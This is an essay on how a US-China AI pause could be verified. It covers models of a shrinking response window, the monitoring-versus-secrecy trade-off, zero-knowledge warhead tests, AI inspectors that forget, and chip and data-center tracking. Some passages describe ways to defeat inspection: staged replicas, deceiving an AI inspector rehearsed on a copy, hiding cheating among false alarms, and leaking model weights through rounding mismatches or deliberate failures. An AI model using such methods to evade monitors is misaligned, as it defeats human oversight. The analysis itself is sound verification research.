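Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. The American and Chinese governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. China agrees because it shares the American fear of losing control and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of top human experts and use those AIs to help make more powerful systems safe, before restarting development in 2040.

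*A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a permanent pause, arguing that it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps into a worse race than the one it had stopped. A permanent pause would also give hidden projects longer to succeed. The summary estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips would be traced, and that a country using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a few scattered machines could train a dangerous AI and inspectors could not find them all. The deal therefore has to serve its purpose within a decade or two.

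The estimate for hidden projects is rough. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by one of the plan's authors, says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain.

### How the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modeled how long a country would have to answer a breach and how that time changes during a pause. In the model, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning it absorbs what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

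If the leader halts, the follower therefore needs more than six months to catch up. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Gan's full model, in which research accelerates, takes a catch-up time of 12 months as an input. The figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The model matches this figure only if diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

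If both countries pause and the follower secretly restarts, the leader must discover this and restart its own program before the follower catches up. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

The pause freezes the models, but both countries go on installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret program that begins in month 24 therefore does its own research four times as fast as one that begins on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74. A breach in month 12 would take 8.61 months to succeed. An inspectorate that needed ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow by month 12.

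The declining state in Powell's account can see its rival's power growing. In this case, however, the time left to respond to a breach shrinks while the visible gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same.

### What monitoring has to cost

Cooperation is possible, in Gan's model, when the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

The first half of that condition concerns the chance of discovering a breach in time. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a country that cheats gets 3 if it succeeds and 1 if its rival finds out in time and resumes racing. Keeping the deal gives it 2, so cheating has no expected advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches one half. Gan's payoffs make cheating less tempting. They are 3.2 for a successful breach, 2.5 for mutual restraint and 1.0 for a race, so a 32 percent chance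 is enough. If inspectors would uncover a continuing breach at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the window is halved, m must double to keep that chance the same.

Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, enough monitoring to deter a breach costs exactly 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months. Below that critical window, it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

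| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window at month 18.9, the last date at which both countries would still choose to cooperate. If they need two months to restart their programs after an alarm, that date falls to month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation from the first day. Halving it keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which a breach could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart.

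The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors verifying this. That would make a catastrophe during the pause less likely, raise the value of cooperation, and move the last date to month 25.5.

Deterrence in this sense only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway at the start of the pause would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that expects a successful breach to end its independence is unlikely to be satisfied with monitoring that only makes its rival indifferent between cheating and complying.

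### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the dates as conditional on chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is illustrative. Gan also assumes the follower would have 12 months to answer a breach by the leader. If that window shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

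The assumed risks matter even more. The payoffs above give a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Gan's simulation of the same scenario uses 80 percent because it starts from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic example. At 80 percent, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation is then possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The shrinking window is a fairly general result, but a date like month 18.9 holds only for a narrow range of assumed risks.

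The model also counts falling behind as losing. In the baseline, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first if it restarts on schedule in month 36. The breach is decisive only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for example by coercing the leader.

Even where cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The figure for monitoring includes only the resources it uses, not the secrets that inspectors might expose, which Coe and Vaynman think are the main reason states refuse inspection. On the first day of the pause, each country is ahead by about 0.64 net of those resources, so it would not sign if it valued its exposed secrets at more than that.

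### Plan A's own clock

Gan's pause is more demanding than Plan A's in the compute growth it must withstand. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique by Tom Davidson, reports that compute in Plan A grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but at most doubles each year from 2034 to 2040. In Gan's pause, compute quadruples every year and has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. At the middle of Plan A's range for the later years, ninefold growth would take almost five years, about as long as the planned pause. On compute growth alone, Plan A might just reach its restart date.

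Other features of the plan would shorten the window the United States has to respond. The deal makes all algorithms public. By Davidson's figures, China's share of the world's compute also rises from 8 percent before the deal to 20 percent in 2040, while the American share falls from 80 to 35. China would then have more than half as much compute as the United States, and this near-parity would make it willing to sign. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has half the leader's compute and relies entirely on its own research catches up in 6.0 months at the start of the pause. That is already less than the critical window, so the two countries could not reach an agreement unless monitoring became cheaper or cooperation more valuable.

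A drawback of a large American lead is that the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would win 55 percent of the control at stake in a race instead of half, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

Davidson worries most about speed. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder, because the plan tries to prevent runaway AI progress while adding chips that could fuel it. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes runaway progress about five times faster. Since the scenario's compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040, he calculates that progress that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however many chips a project has. If an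 experiment takes a week, the next one can't build on its result any sooner. That makes a single day hard to believe, but even several months would be far shorter than the decade or more that Plan A expects a small hidden project to need. That estimate is for a project with 1.5 percent of the chips, whereas the breach that worries Davidson would use the large declared data centers after someone had defeated the monitoring.

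The AI Futures Project knew about this danger and proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in response. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, where the United States could destroy them. Chips would also stop working unless they received regular coded messages from the other side. This response is much harsher than Gan's, in which the wronged country merely resumes racing, and it could work much faster. Davidson doubts that inspectors would notice a breach within days, and doubts even more that a government would order the destruction if it would lose most of its own economy by doing so.

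Davidson leans toward freezing the number of chips instead and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only while compute grows, so a freeze would stop it from shrinking. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that such a version would meet Davidson's objection and be easier to enforce. Plan A expands compute partly because better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. Davidson adds that extra compute can be used for safer AI, such as large models that reason in text people can read, and he isn't sure which version is better.

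Neither Gan nor the AI Futures Project expects AI to make an agreement permanent. Gan proves that if compute keeps growing while the price and value of monitoring stay the same, a long enough pause will reach a date after which the parties would no longer choose to keep it. Better inspection could postpone that date, and a shorter pause could end before it. Plan A would use the time to build an AI that people can trust. Once confidence in it was very high, perhaps around 2040, governments would give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to decide policy. This resembles the enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides*, except that Plan A would require the AI's reliability to be established before anyone handed over the weapons.

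## Can inspection prove compliance without exposing secrets?

Plan A would open nearly all of both countries' AI data centers to foreign auditors. Governments have usually refused such thorough inspection because they feared it would reveal other secrets. Coe and Vaynman built a model to show when that fear prevents a deal.

### How much openness a deal needs and how much it can stand

Their model has two states, a host that could build up its arms and an inspector that wants to prevent this. In each period the inspector either offers terms or stops bargaining and takes a costly step such as sanctions, an arms buildup of its own or war. The host decides whether to admit monitors and whether to spend money on arming in secret. Secret arming may take several periods to succeed, and the inspector may notice it before then. Monitors on the host's territory make detection more likely.

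Without a deal the host arms, since a stronger host can demand better terms, and the inspector either tolerates this or fights. A deal spares both sides these costs, so the inspector can afford to reward the host for complying. In the simplest case the inspector relies on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the inspector detects an attempt in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the host would be with the new arms than if the inspector had caught and punished it. S is the total the two sides save by having a deal, and δ is the discount factor. The right side is the expected gain from one secret attempt. The left side is what the host risks, because it loses its reward if the inspector detects the attempt or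 the new arms appear. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side.

Monitors inside the country can raise τ as high as the parties like, but they also learn other things, such as where the host keeps its missiles or how little ammunition it has. A second requirement for a deal is therefore that the inspector still prefers it to using this knowledge in an attack or an arms race. If the inspector wouldn't, the host can foresee this and will keep the monitors out.

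The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier roughly illustrate both requirements. A kept deal is worth 2, a successful breach 3 and open conflict 1, so the host complies, as before, if the inspector has at least a 50 percent chance of catching a breach in time. Suppose this chance also measures the inspector's level of access, and that complete access would raise the value of a conflict to the inspector from 1 to 2.5, with partial access raising it in proportion. Conflict then becomes as attractive to the inspector as the deal at 67 percent access, so any level between 50 and 67 percent meets both requirements.

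| Value of a successful breach to the host | Value of conflict to an inspector with complete access | Access needed to deter a breach | Most access the host can safely allow | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50–100% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 50% | 67% | 50–67% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 33% | None |
| 11 | 1 | 90% | 100% | 90–100% |
| 11 | 2.5 | 90% | 67% | None |

The range vanishes if access exposes too much, and can also vanish if the prize for cheating grows while the secrets stay the same. The table keeps the terms of the deal fixed, whereas Coe and Vaynman let the states adjust them. Better terms for the inspector could make the deal in the last row work (if the host gives up 0.5, any access of at least 95 percent works), but no terms could make the deal in the third row work.

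The rows where conflict is worth only 1 illustrate their most surprising result. If monitoring exposes nothing of military use, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring never has to be perfect. They reason that an inspector with perfect monitoring would learn of a breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. The deal would therefore make it no less safe, and both sides would save the expense of arming.

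This is the best theoretical support for the AI optimists. If AI could reveal only whether a state complies, rivals could reach a deal even over a decisive weapon. The result assumes that a state can't arm much in one period, so the inspector always has time to react. AI could break this assumption by shrinking the response window, as Gan describes.

### Iraq and the interwar powers

Between 1990 and 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on Iraq, encouraged rebellion there, bombed it and finally invaded, largely to end Iraq's pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996. Both governments would have done better with a deal in which Iraq disarmed and proved that it had done so.

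American intelligence could not have policed such a deal from outside. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear program before the Gulf War and most of its biological program for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. To inspect adequately, inspectors would have needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office ran his bodyguard. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

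On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide. In Coe and Vaynman's model that inference is unsafe, because a host without a deal refuses monitors to protect its position in a conflict, even when everyone already knows it is arming.

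Inspection can also expose military weakness, as Britain feared between the world wars. The great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces in those years but never agreed on any. Spies could not reliably detect a breach, because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscription could expand an army quickly. Battleships took years to build in plain view, and the powers did limit those. Inspectors could have checked land and air forces, as Allied supervisors had done in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspection. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown the French that Britain could not keep its promise to defend them against Germany. American officials feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defenses of the Philippines.

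Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from these two cases and the Cold War. Together these account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is hard to dismiss as rare. It is less clear that the trade-off alone prevented a deal, especially in Iraq, where Saddam planned to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

In principle, a third party could remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host complies. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to suspect infiltration. Rivals seldom try this. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 verification mechanisms in two-party agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of them.

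### Proving that a warhead is real without revealing its design

The most developed attempt to replace the third party with physics and mathematics concerns nuclear warheads. Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors would want to know that it isn't a dummy, but the measurements that would show this also reveal how to build a real warhead. The traditional solution is an "information barrier," a computer that takes the full measurement and shows only a green or red light.

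In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain why this has been so hard. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to report a pass. More complicated electronics make it harder to satisfy either of them. They therefore proposed a method that never measures the secret.

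They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without showing why. Ordinary proofs usually show why as well. For example, the natural way to prove that 91 is not prime is to write it as 7 × 13, which reveals its factors.

In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and chooses a new number for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from a bag and how many were already in the bucket. If Alice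 had rigged one pair to hide a difference, it would escape Bob's check only one time in ten. Two rounds would cut that to one in a hundred.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. The inspector first needs one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps taken from a missile the inspector chooses. The host secretly preloads sets of detectors with the "negative" of that warhead's neutron image. When neutrons pass through a genuine warhead onto a preloaded set, the image and its negative add up to the same featureless picture the detectors would record with nothing in the way. If the warhead is fake, the picture shows visible differences.

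A dishonest host could prepare a different negative to match its fake, but the inspector decides at random which negative goes with which object. With one genuine warhead and one fake, the host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in the first round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 95 percent after five rounds. Simulations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) indicated that the method could detect the removal of nuclear material while revealing nothing else.

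Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested zero-knowledge comparison on patterns of two-inch steel and aluminum cubes hidden under a hood. Their detectors had no electronics to hack. Neutrons formed bubbles in a gel-like material, and the researchers counted the bubbles. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts varied only as much as chance would predict. Three altered patterns were clearly detected. A fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminum, was borderline and would have needed more rounds of measurement.

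Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) have since moved the work to uranium in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Their experiment relies on uranium-235 absorbing neutrons of particular speeds. The device counts neutrons arriving at one such speed and at another where uranium absorbs few, and shows the inspector only those two counts. The ratio between them was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for a depleted-uranium fake, a difference that chance would produce about once in a billion tries. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps the inspector from working out the design from the counts. The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray, and only 15 of them ever carry the raw signal.

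Even so, both sides still have to take a good deal on trust:

- The inspector must trust the reference warhead. If that is a fake, every matching fake will pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls the question of how to establish a genuine one open, since the answer needs classified knowledge of how a country has handled its stockpile.
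- The host must trust its own preparation. Philippe and colleagues note that the secrecy guarantee holds only if the host follows the protocol, so a careless host, like a cheating one, may reveal part of the design.
- Both must trust the equipment. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source. They suggest that the inspector could supply many copies of the instrument and let the host take all but two apart. With ten copies, two rigged ones would both survive one time in 45.

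Nobody has yet tested the analog device on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. No state has ever let another verify the dismantlement of its warheads under a treaty.

### Separating the answer from the secret

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) treats warhead verification as one case of a general problem. It uses "structured transparency" for any arrangement that enforces rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, because it shows airport staff that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

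Saddam's palaces were a case of what Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. Inspectors could not learn that a building held no weapons without also learning where its rooms and guards were. If a trusted overseer does the job instead, someone has to watch the overseer, which is the recursive oversight problem. Trask and colleagues think modern cryptography can ease both problems. Several parties can now compute a result from their combined data without seeing one another's share, and can prove afterward that they computed it correctly. With these tools, interwar Britain could in principle have proved that its air force was below a limit without revealing how far below.

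They break the task into five parts. In a treaty, the host's data must stay hidden during the computation, and the inspector must not be able to reconstruct it from the answer. The inspector must be able to check where the data came from and that the computation was the agreed one. Finally, changing the rules must require both sides' consent.

Checking the data is the hardest of these for arms control. A digital signature can prove that a bank issued a statement, which is useful if you trust the bank. Under a treaty, the data usually comes from the country suspected of cheating. Cryptography can prove that Britain's air ministry reported 500 aircraft, but someone still has to count them to check that the report is true.

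### An inspector that forgets

Human inspectors remember what they see, and their governments can question them when they get home. An AI inspector could look at everything, give one answer and then have its memory erased. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests using AIs to inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that rivals jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test models that neither side would let the other's staff access.

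An article in Lawfare argues that software makes a better inspector than a person because every party can check every byte of its code. In a demonstration it describes, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic jointly checked a piece of code, then ran it on private data without revealing the data to one another. However, these were willing partners, and the argument is stronger for ordinary code than for an AI model, because inspecting a model's weights doesn't show how it will behave.

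The host could also practice deceiving such an inspector on an identical copy, because it would insist on knowing exactly what the model was before letting it in. Since the host controls much of what the inspector sees, it could keep adjusting its records until the copy passed them. If the real inspector then passed them too and kept no memory of the inspection, no one could find the mistake later.

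*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, contains the most detailed design of this kind. Cankaya bases it on the judgment that rival states cannot share a chip they both trust. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Thirty years of work on nuclear treaties produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple circuits.

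Cankaya would have each side bring its own computer. The host keeps records of what its AI systems did, and the inspecting state holds only digital fingerprints of them, which don't reveal the contents but would expose any later change. The inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random. The host then feeds the matching records into a sealed room inside its own facility, where both sides' computers rerun the work and AI agents look for violations. A verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree, and by default it lists only which records passed. The design also includes wiping the machines' memory so that they don't retain the records.

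Each government then has to trust only one computer, its own. It also has to trust the guards, the seals, the people who installed the cables, and a few parts simple enough for both governments to examine, such as the fused glass fibers that split a light signal between the computers. Even if all of this works, some information can still leak. A computer could fail on purpose to send its makers one bit, so Cankaya would cap the number of failures.

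Honest answers can also leak secrets. A single yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but the answers to 20 well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in a million. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the machine.

False alarms are a bigger weakness. Cankaya argues that a state cheating in secret has to get past every random check, because being caught once is enough to expose it. A reader of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on LessWrong replied that this works only if an alarm means cheating. AI inspectors will sometimes flag innocent work, and a patient state could hide its cheating among the false alarms until the other side learned to ignore alarms. Cankaya accepts that the parties need an agreed way to investigate alarms, with more disclosure at each step, but has not designed one.

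Such a procedure would need the evidence that is supposed to be erased from the inspector's memory. If the inspector reports a breach and its memory is then erased, the accused state can blame a malfunction, and other governments have no way to judge. Cankaya's design partly avoids this problem because the host has to keep the records. A host that had cheated would have a strong motive to lose them, but the fingerprints would at least show that something was missing.

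If these methods worked as intended, they would move a deal in the table from the rows with no workable range to the rows where inspection exposes nothing. The inspector would still need up to a 90 percent chance of catching a breach, and that chance depends on where it looks. A zero-knowledge test can show that a warhead is genuine but not that the host has declared all its warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes encrypted declarations of a country's stockpile but notes that they would have to complement other kinds of verification. An AI inspector that forgets has the same limit, because it can't search data centers the host has hidden.

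## Can AI chips and data centers be inspected?

Inspectors need to know how many AI chips exist and where they should be before they can search for hidden data centers. Most proposals for limiting AI therefore start with these specialized processors, which companies use to train and run large models. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. They are much easier to count than algorithms or data because they are expensive, they draw a lot of electricity and only a few companies can make them.

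The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an idea of what inspectors would have to check. It measures training runs in arithmetic operations. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, a strict limit given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 operations.

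The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022) to be kept in a declared data center under constant monitoring. Sixteen H100s would have to run nonstop for two years to reach the banned level. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and move all such groups and to submit a register of them, which they would update every 90 days.

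### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center, and the treaty would halt production at any factory where they couldn't. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that such tracking would be technically sufficient today.

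*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates each of 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Analysis of trade data is currently deployable. A chip registry is near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15 percent in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. If 1 percent of those were as fast as H100s and worked together, they could reach the treaty's banned level in little more than a day.

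Sales records help track chips, but the chips often pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers in several countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as low in effectiveness, partly because sellers can forge the documents.

### Confirming where they are

The most promising remote check uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built in at the factory, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because network delays can also slow the reply.

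Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and estimate that it would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have made a rudimentary version work on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. In March 2026, a US House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

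The method can't locate a chip that is switched off, in transit or in a warehouse, and someone who controls the network or a timing server may be able to falsify the delays. These limits may be tolerable when the suspect is a smuggler, but under a treaty the suspect is a government, which may control the network. Treaty inspectors would also need to know which building a chip is in, whereas export controls require knowing only the country. A secret data center could be in the same city as a declared one, and telling the two apart would require timing servers in or very near each declared site.

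Inspectors can check AI chips and data centers by visiting them. Of the six mechanisms that Ansari classes as verification, only physical inspection can be deployed now. But it takes a lot of labor, and the people being inspected can stage what inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines run.

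Cheaper substitutes exist. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspection as moderately effective, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed. They rate another method more highly, though nobody uses it yet for export controls. Officials would pick a chip at random and give its owner a day or two to send it to a nearby US embassy. In a treaty, this would again show only that the chip was in the right country.

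### Establishing what they computed

Electricity use gives a rough first indication of what a declared data center is doing, because large training runs draw high, steady power. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable for this purpose. It can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often it would raise a false alarm.

Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity does better. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the data came from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, software that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent jobs would raise about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 such jobs.

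The draft treaty would let inspectors limit the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a data center serve users but not train new models. But this safeguard is weakening. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds.

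Ideally, the chips would provide the evidence themselves. The H100 has a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed record of what software is running. Nvidia designed this mode for companies that share cloud computers, not for a treaty in which the chips' owner is a government with a laboratory that can take them apart. Ansari reports that, as of April 2026, the mode also could not cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run. A version fit for treaties still requires research and development.

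Several other devices exist only as designs, and the mechanisms that treaties need most are generally the least mature. One design is a tamper-resistant meter that would count a chip's operations. Ansari expects it to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Another would make chips stop working unless an authority kept renewing their license. Ansari also discusses training logs that inspectors could partly replay, but the protocols for checking them are immature. Requiring several governments to approve a training run cryptographically before it can start is still speculative.

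Even if a device were finished, states would have to trust whoever designed and made it. Ansari thinks the greater danger is a flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run, whereas a government could attack individual chips in a laboratory but not thousands of them. The same danger leads Cankaya to conclude that rival states can't share a chip they both trust.

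### Recording traffic without a shared chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around this problem. As in Cankaya's design for a sealed inspection room, each side relies only on its own processors. The aim is to record everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that the host can't secretly send out the results of undeclared work.

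All the data center's cables to the outside would run through a gateway. In each message, the gateway would replace incidental details that could carry a hidden signal, such as connection numbers, with random numbers. To generate these, each of the two sides would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two, so neither side could choose the result. The gateway would then send the messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing couldn't carry a signal.

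A processor that the inspecting state relies on computes a digital fingerprint of the messages' contents, and only the fingerprints go to that state. Glass splitters let each side check what the other's equipment sends. The host keeps the full records, and computers later rerun a random sample of the work, as in the sealed room. If the host misreported one record in 1,000, then 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

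Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues measured its speed only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data center with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times as much. Specialized network equipment already does similar rewriting at 100 gigabits per second, and several gateways could share the load, so this gap is probably not the main obstacle. Storage looks affordable, since even on pessimistic assumptions the hard drives for a year of the host's records would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

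Leakage is more serious. When computers rerun AI work, small rounding differences can change the output, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatches, and a host could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released software for doing so in 2026. The host could still signal through apparent equipment failures, but only at about 1,000 bits a day, roughly one sentence. That is far too little to leak a model, though it might be enough to leak the answer to an important question.

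The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't stop the work itself. It does this only if the building has no other channel to the outside, which guards and inspectors would have to ensure.

None of these methods reveals the purpose of a permitted computation. If a data center ran an approved model and every record matched its fingerprint, inspectors still wouldn't know whether the model was drafting contracts or designing a better training algorithm unless they, or an AI they trusted, read its work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but expected the problem to grow as models improved.

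Their treaty also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence. To check compliance, it relies mostly on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and auditors placed inside high-risk organizations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on how chips are used can't rule out research in secret data centers.

### Looking for hidden data centers

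Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing. The table lists their descriptions of sites of different sizes alongside Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast each could break the training limit and how soon governments could register it.

| Size in H100s | Power draw | What an outside observer would notice | Time to reach the banned level | Expected registration |
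|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusual for so small a building | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |

In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small data centers are also hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data center. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

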